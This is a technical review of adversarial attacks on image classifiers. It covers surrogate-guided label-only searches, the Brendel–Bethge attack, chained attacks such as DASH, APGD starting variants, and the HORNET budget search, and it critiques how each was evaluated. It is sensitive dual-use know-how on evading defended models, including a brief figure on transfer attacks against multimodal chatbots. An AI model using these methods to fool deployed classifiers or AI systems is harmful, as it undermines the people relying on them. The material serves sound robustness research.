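With a well-matched surrogate, Prior-OPT did best, and against ResNet-101 its perturbations were less than half the size of Sign-OPT's. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate for ViT, all four surrogate-guided attacks ended with larger perturbations than Sign-OPT, which used no surrogate. On that pair, Prior-OPT's perturbations were smaller than Sign-OPT's after 2,000 queries (22.7 against 25.3) but slightly larger after 5,000 (8.8 against 8.6). This matches the two-dimensional example, although measuring the prior's weight should in theory have prevented most of the damage.

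The Biased Boundary Attack's poor results are partly due to how Ma and colleagues tested it. They switched off the smooth noise and the mask and kept only the surrogate gradients. This allows a cleaner comparison between ways of using a surrogate, but it understates how well the published attack performs. Even so, after 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, the reduced version was well ahead of Sign-OPT, at 28.4 against 48.2, and it lost its lead only later.

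Adding surrogates helped Prior-OPT most when a single surrogate was a poor match for the target model. Against the Swin Transformer, its mean perturbation fell from 9.63 with ResNet-50 alone to 4.90 with two surrogates and 2.58 with five. Against ResNet-101, going from one surrogate to five reduced the mean perturbation only from 2.16 to 1.61.

Prior-OPT also worked against CLIP, whose training on images and captions differs greatly from that of the surrogates. With 10,000 queries and the typical change limited to about 8 levels, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images. Prior-OPT succeeded on 51.4% with one surrogate, ResNet-50, and 89.8% with five.

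Ma and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates to attack adversarially trained models. Prior-OPT gave the best results with two of these surrogates, which supports the earlier evidence for matching the surrogate's training to the target's.

On CIFAR-10, SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT overtook Prior-OPT and performed best across tests on four target models, all with ResNet-110 as the surrogate. The images' small number of dimensions may explain this, since at a cosine similarity of 0.1 between the prior and the true gradient, Prior-OPT's extra binary searches gain nothing over using more random directions.

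Prior-OPT was also less reliable in targeted attacks. It generally did better than Prior-Sign-OPT before 5,000 queries but worse afterward. Against ViT with two surrogates, the mean perturbation size after 20,000 queries was 7.54 for Prior-Sign-OPT, 8.27 for Sign-OPT, and 12.65 for Prior-OPT.

Ma and colleagues suggest that when the prior's cosine is small, measuring it wastes queries. A targeted prior is also harder to define, because a direction that leads to the chosen class on the target model may lead to another class on the surrogate, or to none. The attack then uses the wrong class that the surrogate assigns just beyond the target model's boundary distance or, if it assigns none there, the first wrong class along the ray. The gradient may therefore come from the boundary of a class the attacker doesn't want.

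The results also depend on which distance is used. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on GC ViT with two surrogates, Prior-OPT had a smaller mean distance than Sign-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries, but the largest of the three after 10,000 (0.122, compared with 0.098 for Sign-OPT and 0.079 for Prior-Sign-OPT).

### What a PGD start adds to a guided search

A ray search keeps only the direction of its starting image. In the earlier comparison on five targets, starting from a PGD direction helped Prior-OPT little after 10,000 queries. The results for SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT differ, as do those from early in the search. The table shows mean ℓ2 perturbation sizes for two of the five targets. The surrogate is ResNet-50 for ResNet-101 and ConViT for GC ViT.

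| Target | Search | 1,000 queries: usual / PGD start | 10,000 queries: usual / PGD start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | SQBA | 8.87 / 6.88 | 3.56 / 2.96 |
| | Prior-Sign-OPT | 34.15 / 5.42 | 3.02 / 2.05 |
| | Prior-OPT | 18.36 / 4.93 | 2.16 / 2.11 |
| GC ViT | SQBA | 19.31 / 15.65 | 5.06 / 4.37 |
| | Prior-Sign-OPT | 55.86 / 17.16 | 5.97 / 3.92 |
| | Prior-OPT | 39.50 / 16.95 | 4.45 / 3.96 |

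Across all five targets, the PGD start cut the perturbation after 1,000 queries by 69% to 84% for Prior-Sign-OPT and by 54% to 73% for Prior-OPT. Each step uses about 200 queries to estimate a direction, so 1,000 queries allow fewer than five steps, and early results depend heavily on the start. Using fewer random directions per step also improved early results but made later ones worse. The PGD start cut SQBA's perturbation by only 13% to 22%, since SQBA's usual start already comes from a surrogate gradient.

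Without a PGD start, SQBA was well ahead of Prior-OPT on all five targets after 1,000 queries, but Prior-OPT had overtaken it on all of them by 4,000. With a PGD start, Prior-OPT was ahead after 1,000 queries on three targets, almost level on Inception-v4 and slightly behind on GC ViT.

The PGD start also helped Prior-Sign-OPT, whose perturbations were still 17% to 34% smaller after 10,000 queries. On four of the five targets, Prior-Sign-OPT from a PGD start ended with smaller perturbations than Prior-OPT from either start. So for an untargeted attacker with one well-matched surrogate, the best combination was usually a PGD start followed by Prior-Sign-OPT's simpler weighting.

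A likely reason is that the PGD start and the later gradients come from the same surrogate and provide much of the same information. PGD moves directly towards the surrogate's nearest boundary, which a search using the surrogate's gradients would otherwise approach over many steps. In the two-dimensional example, a search that starts from the source's PGD direction begins at 0 degrees, where the gradient of the source's boundary distance is zero. The search must then use the target's labels to find the rest of the turn, and measuring the prior's weight precisely helps little. Ma and colleagues did not run Sign-OPT from the PGD start, which would show how much the surrogate still contributes after the first direction.

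## Chained attacks when the target's gradients are available

People testing their own model can compute its gradients, so they don't need a surrogate or a label-only search. They may still want to chain attacks, because a gradient attack can fail on a model that is easy to fool. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) gives three common reasons for such failures: poorly chosen settings, too few steps, and a defence that hides the useful gradients.

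PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong classes. If the correct class leads by more than about 100 in raw score, 32-bit arithmetic rounds those probabilities to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. A defence could cause this by multiplying every score by a large constant, which leaves all labels, and therefore the decision boundary, unchanged. The gradient is still usable on the boundary, because the top two classes tie there.

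Running more attacks of the same kind may not reveal that a model's robustness has been overestimated. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that most attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) built an attack that doesn't use gradient descent, described in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. Models' accuracy under this attack was similar to or much lower than under PGD and Carlini–Wagner, so tests with those two attacks had overestimated some models' robustness.

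### Walking the boundary with gradients

The attack in the 2019 paper by Brendel and colleagues, usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack, follows the same route as the Boundary Attack but uses gradients instead of random guesses:

1. Start from an image that the model already misclassifies.
2. Use a binary search of up to ten steps towards the original image to find the boundary.
3. Compute the margin m(x), which is the log-probability of the correct class minus the highest log-probability of any other class. Its gradient b is perpendicular to the boundary.
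4. Find the step δ that brings the image closest to the original x₀, then take it and return to step 3.

The fourth step solves a small optimization problem:

minimise ‖x₀ − (x + δ)‖ subject to b · δ = −m(x) and ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r

The colour values must also stay in their valid range. The margin is zero on the boundary, so the first condition returns the image to the boundary if it has moved off it. The paper prints this condition without the minus sign, which would double the margin instead of removing it. The second condition keeps the step short, because a curved boundary is approximately flat only over short distances. The attack can measure the distance to the original in any of several norms, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

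In the earlier two-dimensional example, shrinking the PGD perturbation without changing its direction gave a point on the target's boundary at (1.39, 0). The boundary point closest to the original is 0.69 away along the boundary. With steps of at most 0.25, the Brendel–Bethge attack reaches it in three steps, which reduce the perturbation from 1.39 to 1.28, 1.22 and then 1.20.

Brendel and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on six models, using 1,000 images for each. The table shows accuracy after ℓ∞ attacks, with a different budget for each model, and the median size of ℓ2 perturbations. Lower values are better for the attacker in every column.

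| Model | Accuracy after PGD | Accuracy after Brendel–Bethge | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | DDN, ℓ2 | Brendel–Bethge, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 60.1% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 76.5% | 69.5% | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, distillation | 32.1% | 31.2% | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
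| Small ImageNet, logit pairing | 53.3% | 42.5% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 51.0% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The gain varied from large to almost nothing, depending on the model. One of the biggest differences from PGD was on the ordinary ResNet-50, which has no defence to hide its gradients, so gradient masking can't be the only reason the new attack did better. The perturbation budget in that test was 0.0006, less than a sixth of one colour level.

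Extra computation doesn't explain the gain either. The ℓ2 version came close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries to the model, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred. The ℓ∞ version trailed PGD at first because it used its first few queries to find the boundary, but it was generally ahead after about ten. Each step also requires solving the optimization problem. Brendel and colleagues report that this adds little to the running time, though Pintor and colleagues say it takes a relatively large amount of computation.

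### Does the Brendel–Bethge attack need a good start?

Brendel and colleagues mention three possible starting points: random noise, a real image from another class and the output of another attack. The last would make the method a chained attack. But every experiment in the paper starts from the closest image that the model puts in another class (or in the chosen class, for targeted attacks), so the results don't show whether starting from PGD's output would help.

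The number of runs did matter. Cutting the attack's settings from eight to one made the results about 4% worse, and cutting the repetitions from five to one as well made them 15% to 19% worse. PGD and Carlini–Wagner got worse by similar amounts. The rule for choosing the starting point picks the same image each time, so these results don't compare different kinds of starting point.

Results for FMN, an attack by Pintor and colleagues, suggest that an adversarial start is optional. FMN extends DDN, which the 2018 contest winners used, to other norms. It can start from the original image, yet in tests where every attack made at least 1,000 forward passes, its perturbations were on average no larger than its rivals' in almost all cases. The rivals included Brendel–Bethge, though Pintor and colleagues started that attack from randomly chosen images of other classes instead of the closest such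 image.

FMN can also start from a misclassified image, which it first moves towards the original with a ten-step binary search. Pintor and colleagues say this can greatly speed up convergence, because the attack finds the boundary quickly and can spend its remaining steps on refinement. The claimed speedup fits the label-only results in which a good start helped most early in the search.

### Searching for a chain

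*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) automates the choice of attacks in a chain, where each attack starts from the previous one's output. It cites the finding from Hybrid Batch Attacks that starting near the boundary can be better than starting from the original image.

After each attack, the method brings the total perturbation back within the overall budget. Without this correction, three attacks with a budget of 8/255 each could move a colour value by 24 levels. A genetic algorithm searches for a good chain by choosing the attacks, their order, budgets and numbers of steps. It starts with 20 random chains, then recombines and alters the better ones over 40 generations. Chains score higher if they leave the model with lower accuracy and use fewer gradient computations.

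The best ℓ∞ chain for CIFAR-10 began with two runs of MultiTargeted, a version of PGD that tries several wrong classes in turn. The first run took 50 steps and the second took 25. The chain then ran 125 steps of PGD with a Carlini–Wagner loss. It reduced an adversarially trained model's accuracy to 49.18%. AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, reduced it to 49.25% but used about six times as many gradient computations. The difference in accuracy was larger on ImageNet, where a chain found by searching directly on that dataset reduced accuracy to 38.21%, compared with 40.03% for AutoAttack.

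Most chains are weaker than this. The best of 100 random chains left the CIFAR-10 model with 52.09% accuracy, so it was less effective than the best single attack, which left 50.12%. The benefit of chaining therefore depends heavily on which attacks are in the chain.

The largest drop in accuracy came from attacks with no overall limit on the perturbation. Two defended models from a contest to tell birds from bicycles had nearly 100% accuracy against each single attack in the pool, but chained attacks reduced this to about zero. One chain added fog to the image twice and then ran a black-box attack that estimates gradients from random probes. With no overall limit, the second layer of fog thickens the first, so the larger change to the image could explain much of the drop.

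Chaining attacks did little to improve transfer. Mao and colleagues searched for chains on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and tested them on another, for six pairs of models. The chains lowered accuracy by up to 0.6 percentage points more than running attacks separately and keeping the best output on five pairs, and by slightly less on the sixth. The chains that transferred best began with a single small gradient step and left out some of the attacks that were strongest on the source model.

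### Mixing attacks at each stage

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, run all the attacks at every stage instead of choosing one. Their pool has ten, including PGD, Carlini–Wagner and several FGSM variants, plus the option of leaving the image unchanged. Each stage takes a weighted average of the resulting images and passes it to the next stage. The method learns the weights for each stage by minimising

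1.3 · (confidence in the correct class) + (1 − SSIM)

SSIM measures how similar two images are in brightness, contrast and structure. Identical images score 1, but the paper reports scores multiplied by 100.

On a robust CIFAR-100 model, DASH with three stages had an average success rate of 99.77% and an SSIM of 94.43. AdvAD, a recent attack designed to be hard to see, had 79.14% and 83.18. The older Carlini–Wagner attack did better than AdvAD, with 84.14% and 94.38.

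Those success rates are averages over unfiltered images and images passed through four filters meant to remove perturbations before classification. Without a filter, DASH and Carlini–Wagner both succeeded on every image. After the strongest filter, DASH's rate was 99.61% and Carlini–Wagner's was 57.71%. Nafi and colleagues explain that the Carlini–Wagner loss stops lowering confidence in the correct class once the label changes, whereas theirs continues to lower it. Raising κ, the Carlini–Wagner confidence setting, has a similar effect, so a comparison at equal confidence would better show what the mixing adds.

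The same extra push probably helps DASH transfer. DASH examples made on this model fooled two other robust models 89.55% and 79.69% of the time, compared with 51.39% and 56.48% for Carlini–Wagner. With a different source model, however, DASH's average transfer rate was 63.30%, slightly below AdvAD's 64.70%.

Nafi and colleagues also varied the number of stages on the first model:

| Stages | Success without filters | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS |
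|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.85% | 51.88% | 98.48 | 0.0027 |
| 2 | 100.00% | 99.49% | 94.59 | 0.0115 |
| 3 | 100.00% | 99.77% | 94.43 | 0.0139 |
| 5 | 100.00% | 99.98% | 92.92 | 0.0209 |

Nafi and colleagues suggest that the second stage helps the attack escape poor local solutions. But it repeats every attack in the pool, which roughly doubles the computation, and it makes the change to the image much more visible. LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two images look, is more than four times as high.

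The single stage is also an odd baseline, since it succeeded less often than Carlini–Wagner, one of the attacks it averages. The averaging itself may be the reason, because changes cancel when two attacks push a colour value in opposite directions, and including the unchanged image in the average shrinks the perturbation further. A second stage can restore the lost size. Scaling up the single-stage perturbation until its LPIPS matched that of the two-stage version could separate this effect from any benefit of chaining.

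The supplement to *DASH* describes PGD's perturbation limit as centred on the image under attack and doesn't mention pulling the final result back towards the original. If each stage measures its 7/255 limit from its own input, three stages could change a colour value by up to 21/255. The SSIM term discourages large changes but doesn't cap them.

DASH took 0.96 seconds per image on this model, compared with 0.11 for Carlini–Wagner, not counting the time to learn the weights. But weights learned on one model worked almost as well on others, even across datasets, so they can be reused.

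### Changing how PGD starts

A much smaller change can also help. Auto-PGD, part of AutoAttack, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Its loss is normally either cross-entropy or DLR. DLR divides the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change DLR, so it avoids the kind of hidden gradient described earlier.

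In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tried using one loss to start the attack and the other for the rest. The starting phase only computes a gradient before the main loop begins. These are their results on a robust CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps:

| Version | Accuracy left | Time in seconds |
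|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 272 |
| DLR throughout | 68.23% | 276 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 |
| Cross-entropy, a few special steps, then DLR | 67.44% | 275 |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 |
| Targeted version, several classes in turn | 67.29% | 1,938 |

The special steps push the image away from the class that the model ranks tenth, until that class stops changing. With these steps, the attack came within 0.15 points of the targeted version in about a seventh of the time.

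Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to DLR improved on pure DLR in all 12 of the paper's settings, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that cross-entropy is better for starting and DLR for the main phase. The reverse order was worse than pure DLR, but it was better than pure cross-entropy in all eight settings that included it. So in both orders, starting with the other loss was better than using the main-phase loss throughout. Since the running times are nearly equal, this is good evidence that the start can matter, though the gain is small.

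### Random search before a gradient step

*SA-FGSM* (Benchaira and Cherif, 2026) reverses the usual order by using a random search to find the starting point for one gradient step. The search uses simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a local optimum, but does so less often as it runs. The attack then takes one full-size FGSM step and clips the result to the budget.

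On a robust CIFAR-10 model, FGSM from the original image reportedly succeeded 30.9% of the time and Auto-PGD 35.0%. The fastest version of the new attack, which tries only 20 random changes, reportedly succeeded 85.8% of the time. The search probably doesn't explain this gain of about 50 points, because 20 random guesses in 3,072 dimensions provide very little information about direction. In the Auto-PGD tests above, by contrast, all versions came within about three points of each other.

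The paper's own results also count against the search. Benchaira and Cherif say that it looks for images with a high loss, but the formula they print maximises the negative of the loss, which would favour images that the model classifies more confidently. If the code follows the formula, more searching should make the start worse. In all four pairs of dataset and model, the version with 20 changes succeeded most often. Among the three versions with fixed settings, the one with 50 came second and the one with 81 came last. The differences are small, and Benchaira and Cherif found no significant difference between versions overall, but nothing here suggests that a longer search finds better starts. A simple check of whether the search helps would be to run the gradient step from an equally large random perturbation.

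### Separating the chain from the extra computation

Comparing attacks by step count alone is unfair because, as Cinà and colleagues note, some go through the model twice per step, while others restart or tune their own settings along the way. Their benchmark therefore counts every forward and backward pass, stops each attack at a fixed limit and keeps the best example found.

Of the results for chained attacks, Mao and colleagues' come closest to such a test because they include gradient computations. The table gives their results on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

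| Attack | Gradient computations | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Best single attack (MultiTargeted) | 900 | 50.12% |
| Three separate attacks, best result kept | 800 | 49.58% |
| Chain of three attacks | 800 | 49.18% |

Using several attacks instead of one accounts for 0.54 points of the improvement, and chaining them adds another 0.40, or 40 of the 10,000 test images. The chain also beat the separate attacks on the other six defended models, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. These gains from chaining are small but consistent, and they don't come from more gradient computations.

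It may not come from chaining either, because the two methods used different attacks. The separate attacks were MultiTargeted, PGD and PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, while the chain ran MultiTargeted twice and left out plain PGD. A cleaner test would run the chain's three attacks with the same settings, starting each from the original image. *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (2022) includes in its search whether each attack starts from the previous attack's output or from the original image.

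Mao and colleagues also found that longer chains were stronger. The single attack used 100 MultiTargeted steps against each of nine classes, or 900 gradient computations. The best two-link chain used 550, so its advantage can't come from more computation. But its second link used a different loss, and the method counts an attack as successful if any link succeeds, so the gain may come from using two losses. For ℓ2 attacks, where length mattered least, Mao and colleagues say that adding attacks "just means more optimization steps".

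These counts exclude the search for the chain, which took three GPU-days. But a tester can run the search once and reuse the result. The chain found on the first model also worked on the other six, and a new search for each model lowered accuracy by only about another 0.1 points on average.

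## HORNET: finding the smallest PGD budget that still transfers

An attacker who relies on transfer has to choose a perturbation budget without knowing how large a perturbation the target requires. According to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), earlier transfer attacks commonly used 16/255, and recent ones use 8/255 or even 4/255. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested one transfer attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its average success rate rose with the budget, from 4% at 4/255 to 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255.

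Any single budget is too small for some images and larger than necessary for others. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) measured the smallest perturbation that transferred for each image, and found that images whose adversarial examples fooled more models also tended to need slightly smaller perturbations. An attacker could therefore add much less visible noise by setting the budget separately for each image.

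### Testing each budget on a held-out model

*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) does this with surrogates alone. The attack splits the surrogates into training models, used to make the adversarial example, and validation models, used only to test it. It tries budgets of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 levels out of 255 in turn, starting each run from the previous run's result. It stops when the validation models' probability for the correct class falls below a threshold.

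A lower threshold requires a more confident error and therefore a larger perturbation. The validation models also have to differ from the training models, because if they are too similar, nearly every example fools them immediately and the attack stops too early.

A strong transfer attack with one budget for all images had a 63.9% success rate against Inception-ResNet v2. Giving each image its own budget raised the rate to 69.4% and made the perturbations smaller. Liu and colleagues scored perturbation size by averaging 1/budget over the successes, and their scores correspond to budgets of about 8.7 levels when all images shared a budget and 7.4 when each had its own.

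They chose the threshold for these tests by querying the target, and the best value changed with how they split the surrogates. But the method can also work without queries. In a 2021 contest where entrants had no access to the defended models, they fixed the threshold at 0.01 and came first out of 1,559 teams. Human referees judged the image quality.

A validation model can still be wrong about whether a particular image's adversarial example will fool the target. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) made examples on two surrogates that differed only in their random initial weights and tested them on 100 targets. In about a fifth of cases, one surrogate's example fooled the target but the other surrogate's example for the same image did not. Querying the target once with the example shows whether it transfers.

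### Doubling, then halving

HORNET, which a journal accepted in December 2025, spends a few queries on exactly that. It starts with a PGD budget of 1/255, doubles it until the example fools the target, then bisects between the last failure and the first success. Here is a short run with invented budgets, in levels out of 255:

| Query | PGD budget | Target's label | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|
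| 1 | 1 | Correct | – |
| 2 | 2 | Correct | – |
| 3 | 4 | Correct | – |
| 4 | 8 | Wrong | 4 to 8 |
| 5 | 6 | Wrong | 4 to 6 |
| 6 | 5 | Correct | 5 to 6 |
| 7 | 5.5 | Wrong | 5 to 5.5 |

HORNET returns the example with a budget of 5.5. With a new 40-step PGD run for each query, the seven queries require 280 gradient computations.

HORNET reruns PGD at each budget instead of scaling down the perturbation from the first successful example. PGD can follow a different path under a small budget than under a large one, so the pattern of the perturbation may change as well as its size. But where the source model's loss is nearly linear, the sign of each gradient entry stays the same at every budget, and the two methods give almost the same image. Scaling down the perturbation found at a budget of 8 would need no further gradient computations, but Wu and colleagues did not compare HORNET with this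 method.

The HORNET experiments applied the same search to 41 implementations of fixed-budget attacks, mainly versions of FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD from public libraries, all with default settings. The targets were seven CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the experiments measured perturbations by ℓ1, the total size of all the changes, and ℓ0, the number of colour values that change. This gave more than 1,700 configurations, each with up to 20 queries per image.

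### The optimality score

A success rate ignores how small the successful perturbations are, and a median ignores what happens to the harder half of the images. Wu and colleagues therefore also use the optimality score from the AttackBench benchmark. Cinà and colleagues built it from a curve that shows the target's remaining accuracy at every perturbation size. A good attack makes the curve drop quickly, which leaves a small area under it. The score is

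ξ = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the target's accuracy on clean images and A is the area under the attack's curve. A* is the area for an ideal attack that takes, for each image, the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the comparison. Both areas run from zero to ε₀, the size at which the ideal attack has fooled the target on every image.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest perturbations any attack finds for them are 1, 2, 3 and 4 levels. Then ε₀ and ρ · ε₀ are both 4. Because clean accuracy is 100%, the area under a curve equals the average perturbation size, counting anything above ε₀ as ε₀, so A* is 2.5. An attack that needs 2, 2, 4 and 20 levels has an area of (2 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3 and scores (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 0.67. An attack that needs 5 levels for every image scores zero, even though it succeeds on all four.

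The score depends on which attacks are compared, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adversarial Frontiers*, where they rename it the Attack Optimality Index. In the HORNET tests, the pool for each target contains only attacks made on the same source. A score of 1 therefore means no other attack from that source did better, not that the perturbation is close to the smallest one that would fool the target. For instance, the tests included only one kind of ℓ0 attack, so it scored 1.00 everywhere, even against an ImageNet model that it fooled on just 41.4% of images.

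### Success on the other models

The main comparison uses ℓ∞ perturbations made on an undefended CIFAR-10 model. The table gives the share of images on which each method fooled that model and four defended ones.

| Method | Source itself | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | Gradient-hiding defence | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six minimum-norm attacks | 100% | 0.4–0.9% | 0.5–5.6% | 5.2–5.4% | 0–0.1% |
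| PGD over a fixed grid of budgets | 100% | 66.8% | 99.9% | 59.0% | 74.9% |
| HORNET with PGD | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |

The six minimum-norm attacks include DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and FMN. On the source model, the best of them had an optimality score of 0.98, compared with 0.70 for HORNET, so HORNET is not the best choice when the attacker has the target's gradients.

The middle row is a simplified version of Liu and colleagues' method. It tries budgets up to 0.3 in steps of 0.02 (about 5 levels) and keeps the smallest perturbation that fools the target itself. It uses no validation model, so it doesn't test the published method. On the source, the grid succeeded on every image but scored zero for optimality, because its first step was already larger than any image needed.

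Minimum-norm examples also transferred poorly to commercial systems. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent adversarial images to services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. After adjusting for differences between services and surrogates, three minimum-norm attacks misled the services about 5 percentage points less often than PGD and 12 points less often than FGSM. These gaps are large given that average success over all attacks ranged from 6% on Alibaba's service to 23% on Google's. FGSM's lead over PGD is odd because single-step attacks rarely came first in the HORNET results.

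HORNET was less effective against two other CIFAR-10 defences. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, while a purification defence tries to remove perturbations before classification. From the undefended source, PGD reached 69.5% against randomised smoothing and 53.5% against purification. With an ensemble of sources, it reached 99.3% and 98.6%, respectively.

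The ensemble changes several things at once. It includes defended models, which earlier tests found to be better surrogates for defended targets. It also attacks from each source and keeps the smallest example that fools the target, much as the 2018 contest winners kept the best of 22 directions. If each source gets its own 20 queries, the ensemble queries the target several times as often. Testing a single defended source with 20 queries and the undefended source with 100 would help separate these effects.

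Both targets may also answer with some randomness. Their reported accuracy on clean images differs between the tests with different norms, by up to 2.6 points for randomised smoothing and 3.6 for purification, which would be strange for deterministic models tested on the same images. If a target sometimes mislabels an image by chance, a search that queries it repeatedly and keeps the smallest success will keep some examples that succeeded only by chance. The 2018 contest avoided this problem by requiring models to answer consistently. Sending each final example to the target several more times would show how often it works.

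Wu and colleagues found that five to seven queries were enough for near-optimal success rates and perturbation sizes. This is plausible because once the search has narrowed the budget to between 4 and 8 levels, five bisection queries reduce that interval to an eighth of a level. An ordinary image file can store only whole levels, so further queries can improve little. It is unclear whether "five to seven" includes the doubling queries, because the pseudocode counts them towards the limit, while the description of the experiments assigns all 20 queries to the binary search.

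Some attacks benefit more than others. In the ℓ2 tests on ImageNet, PGD from one source model fooled the three robust targets on 71% to 88% of images, while BIM, which is nearly the same algorithm, fooled them on only 4% to 7%. The gap probably comes from the libraries' default settings, such as the step size, which may suit some budgets and not others.

### Feedback as well as size

The gap between 0–5.6% and 93.5–100% can't be attributed to perturbation size alone, because HORNET also had feedback from the target. It received up to 20 answers and could keep enlarging its perturbation until one worked. Each minimum-norm attack stopped at the source's boundary and sent its result to the target once, with no earlier answers to guide it.

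The fixed grid shows how much this matters. It also uses PGD, with no clever search, and gets 59.0% to 99.9% by trying up to 15 budgets and keeping whatever fools the target. Plain PGD at one fixed budget, without queries, would be the natural comparison for the minimum-norm attacks, but the table doesn't include it.

A fair test would also give the minimum-norm attacks the same number of queries as HORNET. The attacker could compute DeepFool's perturbation on the source model and lengthen it until the target's label changed, as the winners of the 2018 contest did with DDN. If this attack matched HORNET, the poor transfer in the first row would be due to the length of the perturbations, and the direction of a minimum-norm attack would be as good as PGD's. If HORNET still found smaller perturbations, its advantage would come from PGD's direction.

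### Success at any size

HORNET's success rates include adversarial examples with perturbations of any size up to a cap. For ℓ∞ the cap is 1.0, the full range of a colour value, though a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into uniform grey. The published curves for the two hardest CIFAR-10 targets extend to 0.3 and 0.4, or 77 and 102 levels on the 8-bit colour scale, compared with the common budget of 8.

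On ImageNet, HORNET with PGD fooled three adversarially trained models on 100% of images, using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Djilani and colleagues had fooled robust ImageNet models only 0.5% of the time from an ordinary surrogate, using a different attack and a budget of 4/255. These results are compatible because HORNET's search has practically no limit on perturbation size, so it will eventually damage the image enough to change its label. The chatbot figures at the start of this section show the same effect on a smaller scale. The success rate would have been about 28% with a cap of 8/255 and at least 80% with a cap of 32/255.

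The caps may also explain HORNET's lead over the fixed grid. Both methods keep the smallest PGD example that fools the target. If a larger budget never transfers worse, and both methods used the same PGD, HORNET can succeed where the grid fails only by going above the grid's limit of 0.3. On the gradient-hiding model, HORNET would then have needed changes of more than 76 levels to succeed on 41% of all images.

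At such sizes, the source model may contribute little. Mao and colleagues tried random perturbations that moved every colour value up or down by 0.1, about 25 levels, redrawing them up to 1,000 times to find one that fooled a surrogate. These misled the four commercial services on 16.5% to 39.1% of images, more often than many gradient attacks with the same ℓ∞ limit. Across the attacks in the study, success correlated much more strongly with the perturbation's ℓ2 size (above 0.8) than with its ℓ∞ size (at most 0.41). Running HORNET's search with random signs in place of PGD would show how much of its success depends on the source model's gradients.

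Reporting success at several perturbation sizes would solve most of these problems. For tests with full access to the model, Scionis and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of success against perturbation size, because rankings at a single budget are unstable. When they moved away from the standard ℓ2 budget, 17 CIFAR-10 defences changed rank by at least five places. For a transfer attack, even two points on the curve, say at 4/255 and 8/255, would be more informative than a success rate that counts perturbations of any size.

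### When a larger budget transfers worse

Bisection finds the smallest working budget only if every budget above it works too. Larger budgets transfer better on average, and *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found this for every method it tested. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 levels barely changed how many examples fooled the source model but increased the number that transferred by more than 20%. But in the medical imaging tests of *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, average transfer stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks, and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers, as the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255.

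The average transfer rate can also rise with the budget even though some images transfer at a smaller budget and fail at a larger one. PGD makes a new example at each budget, and the example at 4 levels may miss a small region that the target mislabels and that the example at 3 levels reached. HORNET tries 1, 2, 4 and 8, then searches between 4 and 8, so it would never find the success at 3. It would still return an image that fools the target, but with a larger perturbation than necessary. Testing every whole level from 1 to 8 would catch such cases and take eight queries.

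Some defended models break the assumption more systematically. Training on single-step FGSM examples can suddenly fail, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the resulting model as resisting the largest perturbation but not smaller ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that, after this failure, FGSM perturbations cut to 20% of their length worked better than full-length ones. Those perturbations used the model's own gradients, so a transferred example may behave differently. An attacker who suspects such a target should start with a small PGD budget and increase it in small steps.

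HORNET's own figures are hard to reconcile with the assumption. The table gives median ℓ∞ sizes for PGD examples from the undefended source.

| Target | Fixed grid | HORNET |
|---|---|---|
| Source itself | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Gradient-hiding defence | 0.100 | 0.003 |
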